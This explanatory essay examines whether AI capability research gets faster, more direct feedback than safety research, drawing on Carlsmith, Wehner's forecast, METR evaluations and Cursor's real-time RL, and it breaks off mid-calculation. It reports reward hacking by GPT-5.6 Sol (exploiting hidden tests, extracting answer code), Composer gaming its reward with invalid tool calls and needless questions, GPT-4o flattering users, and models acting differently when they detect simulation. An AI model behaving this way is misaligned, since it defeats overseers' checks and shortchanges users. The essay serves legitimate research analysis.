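# Does AI capability research also depend on slow feedback from deployment?

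## What is the claim that capability research gets better feedback than safety research?

Capability research tries to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems able to do more, or to do the same with less computing. Safety research tries to keep AI systems from causing harm or acting against the intentions of their developers and users. The part of safety research that deals with intentions is called alignment research. Capability and safety research overlap, since a technique that makes a chatbot follow instructions more faithfully can make it both safer and more useful.

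Capability and safety research both use a feedback loop, in which a researcher makes a change, measures its effect and uses the result to choose the next change. For example, a capability researcher might alter the training recipe for a language model, which learns by predicting the next word in a large body of text. The researcher trains a small model with the new recipe and measures its cross-entropy loss, which is how badly it predicts, on text it has not seen before. If the loss went down, the researcher keeps the alteration.

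A safety research loop can work the same way. In Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, AI agents acted as researchers, proposing training methods and data to reduce failures such as deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its restrictions). Public benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule) measured the results. Across ten kinds of failure, the agents' best methods significantly reduced the failure they targeted.

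Both examples rely on offline evaluation, which is any test a developer runs on a model without live users. Deployment feedback is what a developer learns from a system in real use, through ratings, behaviour, complaints, incidents and revenue. Many writers on AI risk hold that capability research can rely on offline evaluation, which is quick and clear, while safety research has to wait for failures that appear only after release. If they are right, capability will tend to advance faster than safety for reasons that have little to do with anyone's priorities.

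### Delay, directness and cost of failure

People who call safety feedback "slow" usually mean more than feedback delay, the time between making a change and learning whether it worked. They also have in mind directness, which is how closely a measurement tracks what the researcher cares about, and the harm a failed test could do, which determines whether anyone can run the test at all.

Feedback can have some of these properties without the others. A coding benchmark can return a score the same day, and a bad score hurts nobody, but the score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for whether the model would help a working programmer. Revenue is much closer to what a company wants, but it arrives late. The most direct test of whether a very powerful AI system would abuse control over important institutions would be to give it that control and watch. That test might give an answer quickly, but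 nobody could responsibly run it.

People who complain about slow feedback may actually be objecting to indirect feedback, or to tests that are too dangerous to run, and these problems need different remedies. A faster computer shortens a delay but doesn't fix a proxy that measures the wrong thing. Much of the worry about alignment research is that its feedback is indirect. For example, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that the field contains many fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise, so automating it could produce safety assessments that are convincing but badly wrong.

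### Carlsmith's three classes of research

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, gives the most careful version of the claim. His question is whether AI systems could do alignment research as well as the best human experts, and he thinks much depends on whether people can tell good research from bad. (He also writes of an "AI capabilities feedback loop", by which he means something else: AI systems speeding up the work that produces more capable AI systems.)

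Carlsmith gives two reasons why good evaluation makes work easier to automate. First, developers can train directly on the evaluation. In reinforcement learning, a model tries things and training adjusts it towards whatever scored higher, so a model can practise any task that has a dependable score. Second, even without such training, people who can see whether an AI system did a job properly can keep changing their methods until it does. Where evaluation is weak, Carlsmith expects several problems. The system may play to the evaluator's biases. It may cheat, which researchers call reward hacking, for example by getting round the tests meant to check its code. Or the evaluators may not know how to judge its output.

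Software work offers some support. Beckett (2026), in *The Verifiability Gap in Production Engineering*, observes that language models write code and pass test suites but struggle to change the structure of a large database safely while customers are using it. He grants that training data on such work is thin, but thinks the missing feedback loop matters more. In the title of a post listed in the LessWrong forum's index of writing on *AI-Assisted Alignment*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes instead attributes the models' strength in mathematics and coding to "pretraining data, not verifiability". The two explanations are hard to separate for code, which has both automatic tests and an enormous public record.

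Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. He calls the class that is easiest to evaluate "number go up", where the main question is whether a clearly defined quantity improved. His central example is cross-entropy loss. Capability research includes a great deal of this work, and he reports a common view that AI capabilities are unusually easy to advance because developers can pursue them through many different numbers.

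Carlsmith next considers what he calls normal science, the ordinary empirical work of physics or biology. Its questions are fuzzier, such as whether an experiment was a good one, whether a reading of the results fits the rest of the data, and what to try next. He thinks people still answer them fairly well because experiments constrain ideas, and because mathematics and logic allow a kind of checking that most experts accept. Arguments are harder to settle in fields where experiments or this kind of checking are scarce. Neuroscientists, for example, have limited access to the living brain, and economists often cannot run controlled experiments.

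People judging conceptual research can't rely on experiments or mathematical checks. Carlsmith's standard examples are philosophy and long-range forecasting, and he describes the method as "just thinking about it". The category depends on how people can check a result, so it excludes Einstein's theory of relativity, a great conceptual advance whose predictions others could test and whose mathematics they could check. Carlsmith worries most about automating conceptual research because humanity has a poor record of reaching agreement on conceptual questions.

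None of the three classes belongs wholly to capability or to safety, though people who repeat the claim can easily miss this. Safety researchers have numbers to push down, such as the rate at which a model flatters users or cheats on tests. They also do a lot of normal science, and Carlsmith points out that they can experiment on models at computer speed, look inside them, and often use much less computing power than capability experiments need. Capability researchers need taste and interpretation as well as a falling loss curve. Carlsmith's claim is that the two fields mix the classes differently. Some alignment research is conceptual, including work on threat models, theories of agency and the overall argument that a system is safe to release. Research can also change class. For example, more capable models can make it possible to test ideas about AI deception that were once pure theory.

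His other argument concerns the consequences of failure. Reward hacking and sycophancy affect capability research too, so they should slow it down, and companies have strong commercial reasons to solve them. But if a flawed evaluation spoils a training run, the developer loses time and money and tries again, whereas if the argument that a dangerous system is safe relies on a flawed evaluation, there may be no second attempt, or only a very expensive one. This difference would remain even if both kinds of research could measure their results equally quickly and directly.

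Carlsmith treats all of this as uncertain. He says that he is not a capability researcher, and that it is not yet clear whether conceptual research will be much harder to automate in practice, since current models already seem to him decent at philosophy.

### Wehner's forecast

Jan Wehner's LessWrong post *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* (2026) quantifies the argument by forecasting the order in which areas of AI research will speed up tenfold through automation. At that speed, a field makes in one year the progress that would take ten years with today's tools. Wehner sketches two scenarios to show why the order matters. In one, capability research reaches that speed in 2030 and alignment research only in 2032, by which time it lags far behind. In the other, safety research speeds up first, while capability progress still waits for more computing power, and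 researchers solve the key safety problems before anyone urgently needs the answers.

He scored ten areas, five in safety and five in capabilities. The safety areas are interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), alignment theory, scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise work they cannot easily check unaided), AI control (limiting the damage a model could do if it turned against its developers) and dangerous capability evaluations. The capability areas are algorithms for pre-training (the long first phase, in which a model learns from text), methods for post-training (the refinement that follows), data generation, agent scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks) and the efficiency of training and running models.

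Each area received a score from 1 to 10 on seven factors, where 10 means easiest to speed up. Wehner weighted the factors by how important he judged them to be, and an area's total is its weighted average:

total = (sum of weight × score) ÷ (sum of weights, which is 8.6)

The table below averages his published scores over the five areas on each side. The last column shows each factor's contribution to the gap between the two sides, calculated as weight × (capability average − safety average) ÷ 8.6.

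| Factor | A high score means | Weight | Safety | Capability | Contribution to gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback quality | clear, easily available criteria of success | 2.5 | 3.43 | 7.50 | +1.18 |
| Compute or labour | progress needs extra labour more than extra computing | 2.5 | 8.07 | 4.45 | −1.05 |
| Insight or engineering | routine engineering more than new ideas | 1.5 | 4.94 | 7.09 | +0.38 |
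| Task length | short tasks | 1.0 | 5.52 | 5.57 | +0.01 |
| Economic incentive | companies want to automate the area | 0.5 | 3.95 | 9.13 | +0.30 |
| Scheming risk | little to lose if AI systems secretly sabotage the work | 0.4 | 1.20 | 8.60 | +0.34 |
| Data availability | many papers and open codebases | 0.2 | 3.25 | 6.80 | +0.08 |
| Total | | 8.6 | 5.21 | 6.45 | +1.24 |

Capability research scores higher than safety research on feedback, 6.45 to 5.21. Agent scaffolding scores highest at 7.35, followed by training efficiency at 7.09, and alignment theory scores lowest at 4.04. But three safety areas score higher than pre-training algorithms, a capability area that scores only 5.37 because its experiments use so much computing power.

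Feedback quality accounts for 1.18 of the 1.24 points separating capability research from safety research. If both had the same feedback score, the gap would shrink to about 0.06, which is negligible on this scale. The remaining factors nearly cancel. Safety research gains 1.05 points because extra labour helps it more, and loses 1.11 through the other five factors together. Removing feedback quality from the model leaves agent scaffolding ranked first, but moves dangerous capability evaluations up to second, AI control up to third, and pre-training algorithms down to last.

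Capability and safety research differ more on scheming, the possibility that AI systems deliberately undermine the research they do, than on any other factor in the table, but its weight is low. Wehner halved that weight because he was unsure whether scheming will arise. He wrote in a reply to a reader that removing the factor entirely would not change his conclusion, and with equal scheming scores the gap is still about 0.9. He added that feedback was the consideration that moved him most.

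The forecast is therefore not evidence that safety research has worse feedback, because its ranking follows from that premise. Wehner took the idea that feedback quality is critical partly from Carlsmith, so the two are not independent sources.

Wehner's scores are opinions, as he acknowledges. He spent about a week on the project and calls the uncertainty high. He based his own ratings mostly on skimming papers and reading AI-written reports about the day-to-day work in each area, though he also counted papers on Google Scholar to help judge data availability and had a small AI model rate ten papers per area for creativity. He then asked Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT for their ratings and averaged the two sets, with weights of five for his own and three for the chatbots'. The chatbots' ratings are less independent of his than one would like, since the models were presumably trained on the same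 essays about why alignment is hard to measure.

The weights matter less than the scores. Halving the weight on feedback quality still leaves capability research ahead by about 0.76. If the amount of training data is what makes work easy for AI, as Byrnes's title has it, data availability should count for more than feedback quality. Swapping their weights, so that data counts for 2.5 and feedback for 0.2, still leaves capability research ahead by about 1.1, because Wehner rated it well ahead on data too. A reader can therefore reject the premise about feedback and still reach nearly the same ranking.

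The choice of areas is more questionable. Alignment theory has the lowest feedback score in the table, 1.38, and has no counterpart on the capability side. Without it, the gap in feedback scores narrows to about 0.95. One reader objected that the capability list covers only improvements to current language models and leaves out work like the invention of the transformer, the design those models are built on. Wehner agreed that his forecast would become much less relevant if progress came from a new approach. Such breakthroughs are rare and hard to recognise in advance, so including them might well have lowered the capability side's score for insight, and perhaps its score for feedback.

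Wehner defines "feedback quality" as whether clear and easily available criteria for success exist, so it mostly measures directness. Dangerous capability evaluations get only 3.62 even though an evaluation is itself a test with a score, presumably because it is hard to know whether the test captures the danger. Of the seven factors, task length is the closest to delay, and capability and safety research are level on it. Even that may be too favorable to capability research, since Wehner said he was happy to defer to a reader who suggested that its tasks are the longer ones. Cost of failure is not a factor, so Carlsmith's point about second attempts isn't counted and would, if anything, widen the gap.

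Wehner thinks the low feedback scores can improve. He urges safety researchers to make more of their problems measurable, for instance by building models with known flaws to test detection methods on, or by simulating contests between a misbehaving AI and the safeguards around it. With his weights, raising the average safety feedback score from 3.4 to about 5.6 would halve the gap.

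## How far can capability research go without users?

The measurements capability researchers use every day are a better guide to the quality of their feedback than Wehner's ratings are. Some of these measurements need no users, but they differ widely in how long they take and how much they miss.

### Prediction error and efficiency

The quickest general signal is cross-entropy loss on text held out of training. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. The loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next:

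loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token | the tokens before it)

Here N is the number of tokens in the test text, and the sum runs over all of them. Researchers often report perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A model with a loss of 2 has a perplexity of about 7.4, so on average it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among about seven equally likely tokens.

Computing the loss of a finished model takes minutes, but training the model takes far longer. Researchers therefore try most ideas on small models, which train in hours or days, and hope that the improvements carry over to large ones. Large runs finish much less often. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, finished training three internal models between July and October 2026. Wehner's detailed scores are consistent with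 this. He gave pre-training algorithms 7.5 for feedback but only 3.12 for task length, and 2.12 on the factor that is higher for work limited more by labour than by computing power.

Loss doesn't measure most of what people want from a model, such as whether it follows instructions or finishes a long job. Post-training can make a model much more useful without lowering its loss. One commenter on Wehner's forecast expected loss to become a weaker signal even for pre-training once new text starts to run out, which they put in the early 2030s.

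Efficiency is simpler still to measure. The researcher holds quality fixed and records how much computing or time the model needs, for example how much computing a training run takes to bring the loss down to 2, or how many tokens per second a given chip produces from the same model. Timing a finished model takes minutes, and testing a training method that uses less computing takes as long as a small training run. Nobody has to judge what the model can do, because the aim is to leave that unchanged. Wehner gave efficiency 9.12 for feedback, the highest mark of his ten areas. These measurements are valid only if quality did stay fixed, and a shortcut such as storing the model's numbers less precisely may leave its average test score unchanged but worsen its answers to requests that the test doesn't include.

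Clear feedback has not made efficiency work easy for AI systems. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a November 2026 account of how coding agents have changed the company's own research, estimates that agents succeed unaided on 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involve writing code to run and serve models. Serving code has to fit into a large system that is already in use, which may be the difficulty that Beckett described for databases. These rates cover only the tasks that staff chose to delegate, so they partly reflect those choices.

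### Environments and benchmarks

An RL environment is a simulated task with an automatic score. A typical one contains software with a bug and some hidden tests. The model edits the code and earns a reward if the tests pass. A single attempt may take seconds for a mathematics problem or hours for a software project, but developers run many attempts in parallel, so a researcher can often see within a day or so whether training is raising the pass rate.

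Capability research without users leaves out tasks that nobody knows how to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, credits reinforcement learning with the gains in coding and mathematics, where software can check the answers. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, such as in choosing a new research direction. It also needs training environments, which somebody has to build. A Russian-language news report on OpenAI's figures, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), puts the success rate of OpenAI's agents at building them at 29%, so people still do most of that work.

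Automatic scores also encourage reward hacking. In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. In one case, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR found this behaviour in an evaluation, but a training environment with the same weaknesses would reward it.

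Benchmark suites cover more ground and take longer. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, evaluating one model means running it six times on every task, about 1,000 runs in all. This takes around a day in theory but at least one to two weeks in practice, because the infrastructure breaks, tasks need repair, and several people review each run that looks like cheating. A company that constantly tests its own models can presumably go faster.

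Benchmark suites leave out the messiness of ordinary work. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, while most jobs involve other people and goals that software cannot score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when reviewers judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. Some widely used coding benchmarks also contain faulty tests.

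### Developers with few users

If capability research needed users, developers with few users should fall far behind. Developers of open-weight models are close to this situation, because they publish the model's parameters and anyone can run it on their own computers, where the developer can't see how they use it. Developers of closed models keep the parameters and sell access, so they can learn from how people use the model.

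The research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into a score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, since January. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months and about 7 points, so the gap has not been closing. In April 2026, for instance, Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6. Three days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which scored 158.2, though the two scores' margins of error overlap.

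Four months may understate the gap. Epoch compares the 8 points with the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. The answer depends on whether we measure how long ago closed models were at the same level or how far ahead the leader is now. The blogger yaroslavvb (2026) draws this distinction with a different index in *How far behind is open-source AI?*. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model at the time had already reached 60.

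The lag is longer on some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in September 2026 open-weight models were about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly. In October they were six to seven months behind on hacking and other cybersecurity tasks. Developers train towards the best-known benchmarks, so a general index built from those tests could understate the gap.

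Benchmark scores can also improve faster than usefulness. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, released its open reasoning model R1 four months after OpenAI's o1-preview, as the LessWrong post *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* recounts. Yet Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, claim that no one used R1 for economically valuable work. They think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, released in 2026, can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow. DeepSeek matched OpenAI's scores within months, but if Cloutier, Kan and colleagues are right, open-weight developers needed well over a year more to produce a model businesses would pay to use.

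Meta's experience shows that a large audience isn't enough to keep a company's models competitive. Its social networks had billions of users when it fell behind with its Llama 4 models in 2025. A year later, its Muse Spark model scored 155.1 on Epoch's index, within three points of the best OpenAI model from the month before. Meta had an enormous audience both times, so audience size cannot explain the difference. But Meta's case provides little evidence about the value of feedback from people who use a model for work, because people scrolling through Facebook don't produce evidence about whether a model can fix a bug.

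The short lag of open-weight developers also doesn't prove that users are unnecessary, because these developers may benefit from users indirectly. One way is distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs. If OpenAI learns from its users that people prefer a certain way of answering, ChatGPT's answers will reflect that preference, and a rival that trains on those answers will learn it without needing its own users. Developers can also buy preference data, in which paid workers compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. And leading companies and universities publish methods, which saves followers from repeating failed attempts.

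All of these would let a follower stay a few months behind while making it hard to overtake the leader. Epoch finds this pattern, but it is equally consistent with offline evaluation being enough and with some company having to learn from users before others can copy the lesson. A developer with few users that led the field for a sustained period would be much better evidence that offline evaluation is enough. Bought preference data is a partial exception, since it shows that paid judges can stand in for customers on some questions.

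METR's 11-week study of Anthropic, between August and October 2026, provides another comparison because its results include internal models that no customer had used. The Indian Express reports METR's estimate that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to help from AI.

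The estimate is fragile. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the comparison includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also warned that the index covers easily verified tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement. So the study gives good reason to think that developers can raise scores on verifiable tasks before release, but much less reason to think that usefulness rises as fast. Anthropic also built these models with money and experience from earlier models that had many customers.

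A company can get feedback on an unreleased model from its own staff. Using real research tasks inside the company, OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate rose between March and October 2026 from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. This kind of deployment feedback is fast and needs no customers, but it comes from people who mostly write code and run experiments. Anthropic's staff were much more enthusiastic in informal polls, estimating that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence.

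### When tasks take weeks

A commenter on Wehner's forecast argued that capability research will lose its quick feedback as models improve. The commenter reasoned that nearly all such research tries to get more ability for a given cost, so researchers need to measure ability. Once a model succeeds at most tasks that take a week, the natural way to tell whether the next model is better is to give it harder, longer tasks and wait. Researchers must then either speed up those tests or rely on a proxy that is easier to measure. The commenter exempted efficiency research, where ability stays constant, and pre-training, where perplexity is already a good proxy, but expected the problem to grow everywhere else.

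The same reader thought that safety research would suffer less. Nobody could responsibly give a system power just to see what it would do, so safety researchers already rely on proxies, many of which give results quickly. This is a fair point about delay, but quick results help only if the proxies track the danger.

METR's work on time horizons is the best available test of the argument about capability. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR measures length by how long skilled people take, then fits a curve that can be written as

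P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

where t is the human time for a task, h is the model's time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half.

Time horizons are an uneven measure of AI progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the speed at which horizons double is fairly robust, changing by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The horizons themselves are less certain, because a systematic error in the human times as large as the differences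 between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

METR released a larger set of tasks in January 2026, but by May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, since it had few tasks that long. When it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the answer depended almost entirely on what it did with the runs in which the model cheated:

| How METR treats cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
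|---|---|---|
| Counts them as failures (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts them as successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. To judge whether the model was dangerous, it instead used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. This is the option the commenter described, relying on easy-to-measure proxies.

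This supports the commenter's conclusion that capability is getting harder to measure, but for a different reason. METR's difficulty was that it lacked long tasks and could not decide what counted as success, not that it had to wait for the model to finish. These are problems of directness, which faster computers would not solve.

Longer time horizons delay evaluations less than they might seem to, because they are measured in human working time. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent working five times as fast would finish a 40-hour week of human work in eight hours, and evaluators could run all the attempts at once. Newsroom America gives the doubling time in METR's original chart as four months. At that rate, horizons would grow eightfold each year, going from 16 hours to 1,024 hours in two years, or about six months of full-time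 human work. The same agent would need 205 hours to do that work, or eight and a half days without a break. That is a serious delay for someone who wants to test a change every day, though METR's evaluations already take a week or two for other reasons.

Models are also getting faster, which postpones the delay. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task in simulations, against 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and scored higher. But writing code faster doesn't shorten the time a task spends waiting for something else. An agent that has to train a model to test an idea must wait for the training run. Much of AI research consists of such tasks, and the commenter's argument is strongest for them.

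Long tasks also make time horizons slower to measure. METR pays experts to attempt most of its tasks, so a task that takes a person three months takes at least three months to time. Where reliable times are missing, it uses estimates or the times of people checking the task. A company comparing two of its own models can skip this timing because it only needs to know which model succeeds more often.

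The title of METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), supports part of the commenter's case, but the researchers add that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America, METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, and some capabilities continued to grow exponentially. METR also tested models on work that requires judgement. It asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Capability research also involves deciding what to test next, and for now METR can find out whether a model does this well only by having its own researchers read the proposals.

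## How do companies turn users' behaviour into model improvements?

A company with a popular product can get human judgements more cheaply than METR can, because its users judge the model's work as they use it. They choose between two answers, press a thumbs-down button, delete the code the model wrote or tell it to try again. Companies use these reactions to train new versions of a model and to decide which version to release.

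### Comparisons and ratings

The usual way to train on human opinion starts with preference pairs, which a developer can buy from paid workers or collect from users by occasionally offering them two answers side by side. The developer then trains a reward model, which gives every answer a score meant to predict people's choices. Reward models normally use the Bradley–Terry formula, which also underlies the ranking on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between two anonymous models:

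P(people prefer A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula predicts that 73% of people will choose A. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions match the choices people made. The developer can then run reinforcement learning on as many new answers as it likes, using the reward model in place of human judges. The reward model takes a fraction of a second to make a judgement that took a person a minute, but its scores only approximate people's preferences, and reinforcement learning will favour answers that the reward model overrates.

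The formula depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to both does not change its result. A score of 3 for an answer about cooking may therefore not mean the same as a score of 3 for a mathematical proof.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings avoid this problem because each applies to a single answer. But they depend on people pressing a button, and they record whether an answer pleased someone, which may differ from whether it helped. These ratings contributed to an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o model flatter its users.

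### Accepting, keeping and leaving

Most users never rate anything, so companies also infer from users' behaviour whether an output was useful. Cursor, an AI code editor, has a feature called Tab that predicts a programmer's next edit after every keystroke. The programmer accepts the suggestion by pressing the Tab key or rejects it by carrying on without it, so the company gets feedback on each suggestion within seconds.

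Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains how the company trains on these verdicts. Suppose Cursor wants the model to show a suggestion only when the programmer has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. It could give a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

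0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so a model that maximises its reward shows nothing otherwise. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and also accounts for the suggestion's size.

Cursor learns from the rewards with a policy gradient method. For each suggestion, the method works out which small changes to the model's parameters would make that suggestion more likely, then multiplies those changes by the reward. Accepted suggestions become more likely and rejected ones less likely. The average over many suggestions estimates the direction in which to move the parameters:

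direction of improvement = average of [reward × gradient of ln P(suggestion | code)]

The estimate is valid only for suggestions that the current model made. After each update, Cursor must therefore deploy the new model and collect fresh data before it can take the next step, which makes deployment part of the training algorithm. In September 2025, rolling out a version and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours. Tab was handling over 400 million requests a day, so each round could draw on roughly 25 to 33 million of them.

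The new model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate, so programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Most of the measurable gain therefore came from withholding suggestions they didn't want. This helps programmers concentrate, but it isn't evidence that the model got better at programming.

Acceptance is also easy to over-optimise. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that Copilot, its coding assistant, originally aimed for the highest possible acceptance rate, which could favour many short, simple suggestions. GitHub began to also count the characters that programmers accepted and then left in their code. Favouring longer suggestions led an early version trained with reinforcement learning to pad them with comments, so GitHub added a penalty for unnecessary ones.

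Companies can also learn from how long users are willing to wait. Cognition, which makes coding agents, trained a model to find bugs in code that a programmer has just changed. The developers measured how long their colleagues waited after starting a check before they switched to something else (Feng, Ling and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing SWE-Check*). They then penalised the model for slowness, with a penalty that rose with the fraction of people who would already have left. For example, if 30% of users had left after 20 seconds, a 20-second check would lose about 0.3 from its reward.

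When the developers included the penalty from the start, the model tended to become very fast and miss real bugs. They got better results by first training it only to find known bugs, which took most of the computing, and then adding the penalty. The feedback all came from staff, who also complained that early versions flagged harmless changes, so the developers changed the training target to put more weight on avoiding false alarms.

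### Cursor's five-hour loop

In March 2026 Cursor described a similar method for Composer, its coding agent, which can read files, run commands and edit many parts of a program to complete a request. The company calls it real-time RL. According to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a cycle runs as follows:

1. Cursor serves a checkpoint, which is a saved version of the model, to people using the editor.
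2. Software in the editor records their reactions, and Cursor collects billions of tokens of these interactions.
3. Cursor's data systems turn the reactions into rewards.
4. The training system calculates how to adjust the model's parameters and updates them.
5. Cursor runs the new version on offline tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, to check that nothing has become significantly worse.
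6. If the results are good, Cursor deploys the new version and starts again.

The whole cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day. Large batches are necessary because the signal is noisy. Although this loop depends on users more than almost any other, the company still relies on offline benchmarks to keep bad updates from reaching its customers.

Cursor checked the results with A/B tests, which give two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users and compare what happens. It tested an earlier model, Composer 1.5, in the setting where Cursor chooses the model for the user:

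| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edit stays in the codebase | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (how long the user waits) | −10.3% |

These are the company's own figures, and nobody outside it has confirmed them. Jackson and colleagues give no baselines, sample sizes or margins of error, and don't define how long an edit must last to count as staying. A longer period would measure quality more directly, since a programmer may take weeks to notice a bug, but it would also slow the feedback loop.

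Cursor trains Composer mainly in simulated coding environments, so it already had an alternative to learning from users. Jackson and colleagues argue that these environments can reproduce the computer well but not the user. A company can copy a set of files, run the agent's commands and check whether the program works. It is much harder to simulate someone who gives a vague instruction, changes their mind halfway through and cares about things they never mentioned. Another model could play the user, but its mistakes about how people behave would become part of the training, a source of error that learning from real users removes.

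Federico Cassano, who led the research on Cursor's Composer 2, explains in Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model can sometimes detect that it is in a simulated environment and then behaves differently than it does with real users. Cursor therefore builds virtual machines that resemble a customer's computer as closely as possible.

### Reward hacking with real users

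Composer gamed its reward even when it was learning from users. In one of two cases that Jackson and colleagues describe, Cursor had been discarding any example in which the agent made an invalid tool call, such as a badly formed request to read a file. A failed task could earn a negative reward, but a discarded one could not, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples. Jackson and colleagues don't explain how they noticed the problem.

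In the other case, part of the reward depended on the edits that the agent made. Composer learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it could not be penalised for code it hadn't written. Asking is right when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward function, nothing pushed the model back towards editing. The editing rate would have dropped steeply if staff hadn't caught the problem through monitoring and changed the reward.

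The incentive in the second case resembles one that Cursor deliberately built into Tab, its autocomplete feature. Tab receives a reward of zero for showing nothing, which teaches it to hold back when a suggestion would probably be wrong. Holding back is often the best choice for autocomplete, but it is a poor choice for an agent that someone has asked to do a job.

Jackson and colleagues think reward hacking is a bigger risk in real-time RL, because the model can exploit any weakness in how Cursor collects and scores data. They also think it is harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas people trying to get work done will object, so each cheat alerts Cursor to a flaw, much like a bug report. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must make the model better.

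The two cases support this only weakly. Users presumably disliked the broken calls and needless questions, but their dislike did not affect the reward, because Cursor had either discarded those interactions or left them unpunished. In the case whose discovery is described, Cursor found the problem by watching a metric other than the reward. Real use gives more direct feedback than a simulation, but the reward is still a proxy, and Cursor's customers had to put up with the model's behaviour until the company corrected it.

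### How many users does an A/B test need?

An improvement of 2.28% could easily be luck in a small test. A common rule of thumb for the number of interactions needed in each group is

n ≈ 16p(1 − p) ÷ δ²

where p is the baseline rate and δ is the difference the company wants to detect, in absolute terms. The 16 comes from 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², which is about 15.7. The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size δ.

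Cursor doesn't publish its baseline, so suppose that 80% of edits stay in the codebase. A relative gain of 2.28% raises this to about 81.8%, which makes δ = 0.8 × 0.0228 = 0.01824. Then

n ≈ 16 × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.01824² ≈ 7,700

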